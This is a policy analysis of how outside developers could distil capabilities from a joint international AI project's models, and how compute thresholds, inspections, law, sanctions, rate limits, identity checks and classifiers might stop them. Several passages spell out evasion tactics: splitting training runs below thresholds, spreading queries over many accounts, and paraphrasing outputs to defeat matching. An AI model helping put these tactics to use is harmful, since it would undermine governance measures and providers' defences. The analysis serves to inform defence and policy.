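A controlled experiment would give two teams the same base model, money, computing power and staff. One team could buy access to the project's teacher model, while the other would spend its whole budget on alternatives, such as writing its own training data or running more reinforcement learning. The team without access should still be able to use every open-weight model, because a real outside developer could. The difference between the two finished models would then measure capability leakage from the project rather than the benefit of distillation in general.

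The teams would have to finish training before anyone compared the models, because in OpenAI's study an advantage that was clear after fine-tuning mostly disappeared after reinforcement learning. Independent testers would need problems that neither team had seen, including some in subjects that the teacher's examples did not cover, to check Anthropic's claim that gains spread. They would also have to repeat the experiment with different numbers of exchanges and with base models close to the frontier.

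The project could then express the result in months. Suppose the team without access improves its model by 2 points a month on some test, and the team with access finishes 6 points ahead. Access would have saved that team three months. A team that starts much further behind might gain more points but still be years from the frontier, so the project would need an estimate for each kind of developer it worried about.

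The closest published comparison is probably in the Qwen3 report, where on-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning on the same student with about a tenth of the GPU hours. Such savings in computing power matter because, according to Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning. But the student was small and learned from its teacher's probabilities. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much of a gap distillation closed, not how much the same money would have achieved without a teacher.

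A base model may also have learned from earlier teachers, because the web pages in its pretraining data contain other models' answers. The experiment would still measure the value of new access correctly, since both teams would start with the same model. But it would miss what the base model had already gained from distillation, so it could not show how much Chinese developers have gained from American models overall. A joint project would not need to know that to decide what access to offer. Before deciding, it could run the experiment on its own models, with its own staff acting as the outside developers.

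### Can a student pass its teacher?

In July, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told staff that distillation would at best let a company keep closing the gap with the frontier, and that surpassing it would be difficult, according to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase cited by Hindustan Times. ByteDance has other sources of revenue, so it can accept the slower progress that comes with avoiding distillation.

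A student can outperform its teacher on particular skills. If the teacher solves a hard problem in 30 per cent of its attempts and a developer asks for eight solutions, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent. The developer can use a program to keep only the correct solutions, and a student trained on them may then solve similar problems more often than the teacher does. A student can also learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another, and become better overall than either. Reinforcement learning can improve the student further, because it rewards any solution that works, including one no teacher has found.

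None of this gives the student correct solutions to problems that the teacher always fails. The developer has to find those solutions itself, through the same expensive search as a developer at the frontier. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times that this limit may become more serious if AI models begin to build their own successors, because that work may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

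How much capability passes through outputs affects how risky it would be for a joint project to pause. If outside developers depended mainly on the project's outputs, a six-month pause would let them approach the paused model's level, but their progress would then slow because they would no longer have a better teacher. A laboratory with plenty of chips and good researchers could still pass the model by using distillation to catch up with little computing power and saving the rest for advances beyond the model's level.

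## Would a ban on frontier training outside the project prevent distillation?

Many proposals pair the joint project with a ban on frontier training everywhere else. The ban would forbid the large training runs that a laboratory would need to overtake a paused project after catching up by distillation. It would probably do much less to stop the distillation itself, because fine-tuning a model on another model's answers takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train a frontier model.

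### How a computing threshold works

Most of these bans apply to training runs above a set number of operations (FLOP). Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, but developers can estimate how many operations the training will take. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. Governments can also track computing power more easily than data or ideas, because a few companies make nearly all the specialised chips.

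Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals whose thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint project may train models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbids all training above 2.5 × 10^25. Existing laws have higher thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California, and regulate large models without banning them.

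The most detailed limits are in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. The MIRI draft has no joint project, although it mentions a globally monitored one as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions later. A joint project's members could adopt the same limits:

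- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans all training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

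The post-training limit is lower because an existing model already contains the results of its pretraining. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using those models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has no separate limit for fine-tuning, and its threshold of 10^27 FLOP is 10,000 times MIRI's limit for post-training. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improve.

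### The size of a distillation run

The usual estimate of the operations in a training run is:

C = 6 × N × D

D is the number of tokens, and N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses for a given token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Of the six operations per active parameter per token, about two compute the model's prediction and four compute how to correct the weights.

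Suppose a student with 49 billion active parameters trains once on 755 billion tokens, the rough estimate for everything that Alibaba allegedly collected between May and July 2026:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (755 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

On 1 billion tokens, or about 125,000 reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each, the same student needs about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The larger run is more than twice MIRI's limit for post-training, so the MIRI draft would ban it. MacAskill's draft would allow it, since it uses about 1/4,500 of the permitted amount. Both drafts would allow the smaller run. It uses about 1/34 of the amount at which MIRI's monitoring begins, so the developer wouldn't have to report it.

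The table gives the number of tokens on which this student could train before reaching each threshold.

| Threshold | Rule | Tokens for a student with 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 34 billion |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on post-training | 340 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on all training | 3.4 trillion |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: extra safety duties | 34 trillion |
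| 10^26 FLOP | California: transparency and incident reporting | 340 trillion |
| 10^27 FLOP | MacAskill's draft: project's permission required | 3,400 trillion |

Well-known sets of synthetic training data fall far short of these amounts. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Stanford's Alpaca set at about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 at 500 million, and the largest set that Guha and colleagues built at 10 billion. Even training the student on that last set three times, as DeepSeek did with some of its examples, would take about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below MIRI's monitoring threshold.

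The formula leaves out the computation the student uses to generate its attempts in reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes roughly a third as many operations per token as training on it, so a developer whose student generates many attempts for each one it learns from could use several times the estimated computation.

The student's FLOP count also leaves out the computing power that the project spent on training the teacher and generating its answers. A computing threshold is a useful guide to ability when most of what a model learns comes from its own training. A student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training, so it may be more capable than its FLOP count suggests. According to Scholefield and colleagues, researchers already disagree about whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or also later training and the computing power used to run a model.

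### Existing models as bases

Outside developers can download a base model instead of training a student model from scratch, which makes a limit on pretraining less effective at preventing distillation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the MIRI draft would allow for a new model. A developer who already had its weights could use them and still add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training.

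*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face website hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, most of them far from the frontier. Licences are also a weak restraint. The paper cites reports that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

Developers can also improve an old base model in stages. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article, describes how DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for different subjects and then distilled them into a single model. NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. In most of these cases the teachers were the same size as the student and came from the same base. An outside developer could similarly train one copy of an open-weight model on a joint project's answers in mathematics and another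 on its answers in programming, then distil both into one model, without a new pretraining run.

### Would leakage level off?

If nobody outside the project trained new base models, the existing ones would gradually become worse starting points for distillation. Their knowledge of recent events would go out of date, but developers could fix much of that with search tools or a little extra training. Their limited size and pretraining would be harder to overcome. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, student models gained more from a larger base model than from extra teacher answers. It is uncertain when a very large student would stop gaining from a teacher, because the largest model that Busbridge and colleagues tested had only 12.6 billion parameters.

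Algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how quickly an old base model would fall behind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match a two-year-old model trained with 9 × 10^24. If the project also used ten times the computing power that trained the old base, its newest model after one year would have about 30 times as much effective training. The old base would clearly be less capable, though not by a factor of 30.

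Leakage would then probably slow but not stop. The project's models would keep improving, and Kaunismaa and colleagues found that student models gained more from more capable teachers. Outside developers' models could keep gaining new skills from the project's models while falling further behind them overall. There is little evidence of how far developers could improve a single base model over several years, because they now replace base models so often.

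The same trend weakens a ban with a fixed compute limit every year, because developers could train better base models without exceeding the limit. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 after about a year and GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, after nearly three. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training methods as well as the training itself, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research would normally be a bad idea.

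MacAskill's higher threshold of 10^27 FLOP would let outside developers keep replacing their base models. Training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a state in good standing could train a base model with about 15 times as much compute and then fine-tune it on the project's answers. Leakage would be unlikely to level off until the project lowered the threshold or its models were well beyond what 10^27 FLOP could produce.

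### Lower limits for fine-tuning

A limit would have to be below 3 × 10^20 FLOP to catch the run on 1 billion tokens. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. The same chips would finish the 1-billion-token run in about five hours. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the authority would have to examine runs that such a laboratory could do.

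Even that would miss small student models. Training one of Guha and colleagues' students, which has 7 billion parameters, on 31,600 examples would take about 10^19 FLOP if each example had 8,000 tokens. Sixteen H100s could do that in roughly 11 minutes. A limit low enough to prevent it would also apply to companies adapting a small model to their own documents, and nearly all the runs it blocked would be harmless.

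A limit on each run is also easy to evade by splitting the work. A developer could divide the 755 billion tokens into 23 runs, each just below MIRI's monitoring threshold, and start each run from the weights the previous one produced. The draft's articles on training do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward the same limit. The coalition could write a rule that counts them together, but it would then need a training history for every model, including those that developers had downloaded anonymously.

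### Inspecting training data

Inspectors could look for distillation directly if they could see a developer's training data. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must provide all its training code and data. The run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the coalition could leave distillation from the project's models off that list. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

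A joint project could help inspectors detect distillation by keeping a copy of every answer its models gave. Inspectors would need software to search a developer's training data for matching passages, since 755 billion tokens is about three terabytes of text. But exact matches would disappear if the developer paraphrased or translated the answers first, as the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did with o1's answers. An innocent developer might also have project answers in its data because customers had posted them online.

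Because few runs would involve distillation, even an accurate test could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the authority inspects 10,000 runs a year, of which 20 use the project's answers without permission. If its test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will correctly flag 18 runs and wrongly flag about 200. The authority would have to investigate the flagged runs further before punishing anyone.

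Developers would also have to show foreign inspectors some of their most valuable and private material. Scher and colleagues mention health records, banking data, trade secrets and classified information. Under their draft, inspectors would view data under supervision, their access would be logged, and they could not take storage devices away. These rules would reduce the risk of leaks, but an inspector could still remember a useful training method.

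### Reporting by data centres

The authority can inspect a run only if it knows the run exists. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to list every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and move those chips into monitored facilities. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing.

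Groups of 16 H100s or fewer would remain outside this system. Scher and colleagues argue that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider impractical. At the same speed, the chips would reach the lower limit for post-training in 73 days and finish the run on 755 billion tokens in about five months. Some students with 49 billion active parameters would not fit on 16 H100s, because their inactive weights also have to be held in memory.

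A developer could also combine several small groups of chips over the internet. Rahman (2026), who also works at MIRI, simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and estimated that two groups of 16 H100s, costing about $1.6 million, could reach 10^24 FLOP within two years. Rahman studied pretraining because it is the hardest stage to spread across distant sites, so fine-tuning should be easier to hide. Rahman's suggested remedies include tracking individual chips, protecting whistleblowers and examining companies' accounts for unexplained spending.

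Even with better monitoring of chips, inspectors would find it hard to tell distillation from ordinary fine-tuning. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, which helps inspectors tell those two apart. But fine-tuning on the project's answers uses the chips in much the same way as fine-tuning on a company's own documents, so a data centre's report would not show which had taken place. To detect distillation, the data centre's operator would have to look at customers' data, or the authority would have to treat every unexplained fine-tuning run as suspicious.

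Governments would object most strongly to monitoring of their military and intelligence data centres. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks there, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might find this unfair. Less intrusive checks would also make distillation easiest to hide for state laboratories, which may have the strongest reasons to build a rival model. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips might eventually reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues think it could take two to five years to develop.

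None of these checks would apply to a laboratory in a state that refused the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could bar such states from renting chips in member countries or using AI models through APIs. Cutting off API access would prevent direct distillation, although a laboratory might still obtain the models' answers through customers elsewhere. The state would also lose access that could have persuaded it to stop frontier training.

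## Can terms of service and the law prevent it?

A joint project could forbid its customers to train models on its answers, as commercial companies already do. Most honest customers would probably follow the rule, but a developer that broke it would keep the model it had trained unless a court or a government stepped in.

### What the companies forbid

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without its permission. Google also considered distilling its models a breach of its terms, according to Toner.

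A ban on training competing models makes sense for a company protecting its sales, but it would suit a joint project less well. An army that distilled the project's models only for its own use might not count as a competitor, although the project would badly want to stop it. The project could instead forbid all training on its answers without permission, then readily give permission for small, specialised models, such as one a hospital trained to sort patients' letters, which would do no harm.

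### Contract

Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?*, a survey of American law, that contract is the most direct legal tool against distillation. A provider can sue a customer who accepts the terms and then breaks them, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer that buys saved answers from a data broker, or sends its requests through an intermediary, may not have broken any contract. If Anthropic is right that SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's contract claim may be against the sellers or their suppliers, whom it would first have to find.

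Some scholars doubt that the terms are enforceable even against direct customers. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that a model's weights and most of its answers don't qualify for copyright, so it is unclear what the company is licensing. American copyright law also overrides some contract claims made under state law, and a court might treat a ban on reusing unprotected text as an attempt to create a copyright by contract. Lemley and Henderson expect bans on competing models to be especially hard to enforce, and would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid. The opposing argument is that enforcing a promise doesn't create a new copyright, because a promise binds only the person who made it, while copyright binds everyone. American courts have disagreed about this.

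Winning the case might not help much either. Courts usually remedy a broken contract by awarding money to cover the loss, and a project that offered cheap access to poorer countries would struggle to show that it had lost any. The project would want the court to order the developer to delete the student model, but such an order is useful only if the court has power over the developer.

### Copyright

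Copyright would apply to people who never accepted the terms, but it doesn't seem to protect a model's answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Tiwari concludes that the answers a distiller collects have no copyright protection.

A more recent ruling probably won't change this. Another appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI lawsuits. Even if courts extend the ruling to AI training, it would help copyright owners of the training material, and a model's owner would still have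 no copyright in the model's answers.

### Trade secrets

American trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It applies to anyone who obtains the information by improper means, whether or not they signed a contract. Answers that any customer can request are not secret, but Tiwari thinks *Compulife Software v. Newman* might still allow a claim.

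In that case, the defendants hired a hacker who collected 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and used them to build a competing service. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that using a bot to collect more quotes than a person could gather might be improper.

Distillers could argue that their case differs from Compulife's. Compulife's website gave the public only implied permission to look up quotes, whereas an API customer pays for express permission to send requests by software. The defendants also copied part of Compulife's copyrighted code to collect the quotes, which a distiller doesn't need to do. A court would have to decide whether collecting answers can be improper when the customer stays within the provider's limits.

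Trade-secret law is more likely to protect hidden reasoning traces than visible answers, because the company conceals the traces and a developer has to defeat the concealment to get them. Toner adds that a developer who used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might also have acquired a trade secret improperly. A defendant would probably argue that it had reverse engineered the model, which trade-secret law generally allows if the product was obtained lawfully. That argument would be weaker if the developer had used false accounts.

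### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate it when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though his reason for searching was not allowed. Tiwari applies similar reasoning to distillation, arguing that a customer with a valid account who collects answers to train a model is misusing the service but has not broken into it.

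The campaigns alleged against Chinese developers are easier to prosecute in principle, because they involved thousands of false accounts, some opened after the provider had closed others. A court might well call that unauthorised access. The law is weakest against a developer that uses its real name, pays its bills and stays within its usage limits. A laboratory would be in this position if a joint project had promised its state access.

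### The companies' own training data

According to Computer Weekly, many people have accused the American firms making these complaints of training their own models on data without permission.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic argued that its training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court agreed for books that Anthropic had obtained legitimately, partly because the resulting system could do things that no single book could. It did not extend the exception to a permanent library of pirated copies.

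The defence that companies can lawfully train on protected books also helps distillers, because it makes it harder for those companies to object when others train on their models' answers, which are not protected. The companies can reply that distillers agreed to terms forbidding this, while most authors had no agreement with the companies. But this is partly because the companies could require distillers to agree before giving them access, while authors whose work was already in circulation had no such opportunity. The companies can also argue that a distilled model is a direct substitute for the model it was trained on, but many authors say AI-written text is a direct substitute for their work.

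AI companies' use of writers' work without payment weakens their claim to be victims of theft, though it would not excuse a developer who broke a contract with them. A joint project would face the same objection from countries whose writers it had not paid. It would have a better answer than the companies do if it licensed its training data or gave those countries a real share of its benefits.

### The American government's response

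In his memorandum of 23 April, Michael Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with American companies, helping them coordinate, and developing best practices for defence. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web notes that the memorandum is a non-binding policy statement and that no sanctions accompanied it. Uren compares these steps to the ineffective American responses to two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft, and criticises the memorandum for leaving out chip controls.

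The administration became more specific in July. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defended distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models but called large-scale, covert distillation of proprietary technology unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, as were additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence.

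Two bills would turn these threats into law. The House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) dates from April, and the Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) dates from August. Both would have the government identify distillers and publish their names. The table compares the penalties in the bills as introduced.

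| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Huizenga and Moolenaar | Hagerty, Kim, Scott and Cortez Masto |
| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add firms that distil after the government's first assessment | The Commerce Department must add every firm the government identifies, including for past campaigns |
| Freezing assets | The president may do it | The president must do it |
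| Waiver | None needed, since the penalties are optional | The president may waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that optional penalties give the president more leverage, because he can withhold them if the laboratories stop. But a laboratory may doubt that an optional penalty will ever be imposed, which is the argument for the Senate's version. Both versions put bystanders at risk. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) calls for changing the House bill so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Just Security adds that sanctions could cause problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

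The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill 43 to 0 (The Lobby, 2026), but Tiwari reports that both bills were still in committee in November. They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A later Congress might revive the bills, since the Senate bill has sponsors from both parties and nobody on the House committee voted against the other.

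Other bills would help the companies defend themselves. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let companies and researchers share more information about attacks (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Just Security reports that companies hold back such information because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell one another. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

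### Why export controls miss distillation

American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, because the customer never receives the model's weights. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former American export official, said in Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to some technology that foreign users reach through cloud services. Wolf cited it as an example of how Congress might update the rules. The bill was in committee in June.

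VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule limits the pretraining of new models rather than the collection of other models' answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese laboratories sooner, because they use those answers in post-training. He said the limits on computing power would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

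Governments could also use chip controls to punish distillation. Anthropic has asked Congress to do this, according to Osmonbekov. The governments behind a joint project might be able to do the same, since MacAskill's proposed founding members include most of the countries the chip industry depends on.

### What a joint project would need

The American bills might not protect a joint project. Both cover only models whose owner is a "United States person", which includes anyone located in the country. A project headquartered in Washington might qualify, but one in Geneva would not. The bills also don't apply to American distillers. They target any foreign person who carries out a distillation attack, even from a friendly country, which is somewhat broader than the "foreign adversaries" Tiwari describes.

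If a treaty created the project as an international organisation, the project would probably be immune from lawsuits in national courts. It could still sue customers, but they might hesitate to sign a contract with a provider they could not sue. International organisations often deal with this by agreeing to let private arbitrators settle disputes. Most countries, including China, have signed a convention that obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with some exceptions. An award might therefore be easier to enforce in China than an American court judgment, provided that the developer had signed the contract.

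A treaty's larger advantage is that it can make governments responsible for firms on their territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to make it a crime for their citizens and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do. States in good standing would have to accept the same duty as full members, since many of the project's customers would be in those states. The treaty would need four sets of clauses.

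**A ban on training use.** Each state would forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to knowingly train a model on answers from the project's models without permission, regardless of who requested them. This would cover buyers of saved answers, whom a contract doesn't bind. The word "knowingly" would protect developers who had unintentionally collected project answers from public web pages. The same clause could include Tiwari's suggested exceptions for legitimate research, testing whether products work together and comparing competing models.

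**Duties on resellers.** The American bills target foreign suppliers who knowingly give accounts to users in prohibited places. They might not cover a reseller that hid a distiller in a permitted country. A treaty could instead require every reseller to identify its customers, keep records and pass on the training ban. The bills exempt services that merely hide a user's location to protect free expression, and a treaty probably should too.

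**Standards of proof.** The project will seldom have direct evidence that a developer trained on its answers. Both bills would let officials infer a user's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with the development of another model. Honest businesses can show some of the same patterns, so the evidence required should depend on the penalty. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, H the harm from leaving a guilty suspect alone, and C the harm from punishing an innocent one. A penalty is worth imposing when:

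p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly closing an account does a quarter as much harm as leaving a distiller's account open, the project should close an account once it is more than 20 per cent sure that the holder is distilling. If suspending a state by mistake does nine times as much harm as failing to suspend a guilty one, the project should be more than 90 per cent sure before suspending a state. These ratios are illustrative, and governments would disagree about them. An independent panel would be more credible to other countries than a vote in which the United States held 52 per cent.

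The project could first limit the laboratory's access and ask the laboratory's government to investigate within a set period, say 60 days. It would suspend the state's access only if the government refused or did nothing, so it would not have to prove that the government had ordered the distillation. A government could still stage a weak investigation, so the treaty would have to give the panel access to the evidence.

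### Who would remain out of reach

If a laboratory in a state that refused the treaty got the project's answers from a dishonest customer, the project could punish the customer's government but might have no legal claim against the laboratory. Developers who learn from a published model distilled from those answers would be harder still to reach, because sanctions on the original distillers would not easily affect them. Just Security cites an analysis of China's AI industry which found that capabilities extracted by a few laboratories spread to others through published techniques and open-weight models.

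The project's members could still cut off non-members' access to chips. According to VOA, a person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. A laboratory facing that loss might decide that distillation wasn't worth the risk. But Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says other Chinese developers rely less than Moonshot and Alibaba on overseas data centres and train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. The threat would deter them less, and would hardly deter a country whose chip supply the members had already cut off for refusing the treaty.

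## Can rate limits, identity checks and monitoring prevent it?

Courts and sanctions act only after a developer has collected the answers. A provider can act earlier by limiting how much each account can collect, checking who opens accounts and monitoring requests for signs of distillation. Commercial providers already take these measures, which make large distillation campaigns slower and more expensive. But per-account limits do little when a developer can easily get more accounts, and a developer can avoid all of the provider's defences by buying answers that other people requested.

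### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. Once an account reaches the cap, the provider's software refuses its requests until the limit resets. This limits how much training material one account can supply in that time, so a distiller who wants more has to use more accounts.

Anthropic's September report describes four campaigns in enough detail to show how thinly developers can spread their requests. The last column of the table shows how many accounts each campaign would have needed if Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges a day.

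| Developer | Exchanges per day | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day | Accounts needed at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 | about 30,000 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | about 77,000 | 273 | about 280 | about 770 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | about 20,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 | about 200 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | almost 30,000 | 5,380 | under 6 | about 300 |

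The Zhipu row covers only the 770,609 exchanges that passed through its tool for cleaning up extracted reasoning. All the figures are averages, and some accounts probably sent far more than others.

A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would have forced Alibaba to find more than eight times as many accounts, and Zhipu nearly three times as many. It would not have affected the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account. To constrain Moonshot, Anthropic would have needed a limit of about five exchanges a day. That would cut off a student asking follow-up questions about an essay and make coding agents useless, since an agent may send dozens of requests to fix one bug.

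Rate limits also do little to stop developers from collecting small, well-chosen data sets. At 100 examples a day each, 11 accounts could collect 31,600 in a month, enough for one of the training sets Guha and colleagues used.

A limit can raise the cost of each exchange. If an account costs c to obtain and supplies n exchanges before the provider closes it, it adds c / n to that cost. Suppose an account costs $10 and lasts five days at 100 exchanges a day. This adds 2 cents per exchange, or about $3 million for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. If stricter checks raised the cost of an account to $200 and the provider closed it after a day, they would add $2 per exchange, or about $300 million for the same campaign. Few companies would pay that. But a set of 1.2 million exchanges, the size of the largest that Guha and colleagues built, would cost only $2.4 million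 more, which a government could easily afford.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Because subscriptions have a flat monthly fee, a team that uses one all day pays much less per answer than an ordinary subscriber does. The agencies therefore advise providers to compare each subscription's use with what its holder pays, and to look for individual accounts that handle as much traffic as a large business.

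### Identity checks

Rate limits depend on a check that stops one customer from opening a thousand accounts. Requiring an email address and a payment card does little to prevent this, since Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable addresses and virtual cards.

Anthropic asks for stronger proof when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers most often used those routes to set up false accounts. A joint project would face an awkward choice over such checks, since its benefits should reach groups including schools, researchers and new companies in poorer countries.

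Limiting identity checks to suspicious accounts spares most customers, but it works only if the provider has already noticed something wrong. Checking everyone would catch more false names, but it would also exclude people without official documents and give the provider a large store of identity records to protect.

Even a thorough identity check establishes only who opened an account, and somebody else may be using it. Anthropic says proxy resellers use API keys (the credentials that a customer's software sends with each request) stolen from legitimate companies. In one hacking case in its September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. People can also open accounts under their real names on someone else's behalf. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory describes StepFun as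 organising its access around pools of its employees' accounts. Those employees could presumably have shown genuine passports, so to catch them a provider would have to ask who employed them and why their accounts worked together.

Identity checks can make accounts harder to get, which makes rate limits more effective. The checks are least useful against a developer with a large workforce or a government that can issue real documents in false names.

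### Classifiers

A classifier here is software that estimates whether a request or an account is part of a distillation campaign. It may examine how the account behaves or what the prompts ask for, such as a full description of the model's hidden reasoning.

A single request rarely gives enough evidence of distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, describes distillation queries as indistinguishable from legitimate ones on the API's side. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might write. When variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, distillation becomes a much better explanation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) argues more generally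 that a signal too weak to detect in one query can accumulate over a window of traffic.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) warns that a distiller can spread its queries over many accounts, each of which looks harmless by itself, and so defeat defences that monitor each user separately.

According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the joint advisory lists several behavioural warning signs, including accounts that run day and night without the pauses a person would take, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use, groups of accounts that act together, and sudden changes in the technical details that identify a user. But an airline's customer-service assistant also runs all night, and a company launching a popular product may reach its limit on the first day. SecureWorld points out that such rules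 can wrongly flag a large customer as well as miss a distiller.

Classifiers have the same problem with false alarms as inspections of training data, because distillers are rare among customers too. Suppose a classifier flags 99 per cent of distilling accounts and 0.1 per cent of honest ones, and 1 account in 10,000 is distilling. Among 10 million accounts, 1,000 are distilling, and the classifier flags 990 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 honest accounts. The probability that a flagged account is distilling is:

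990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9 per cent

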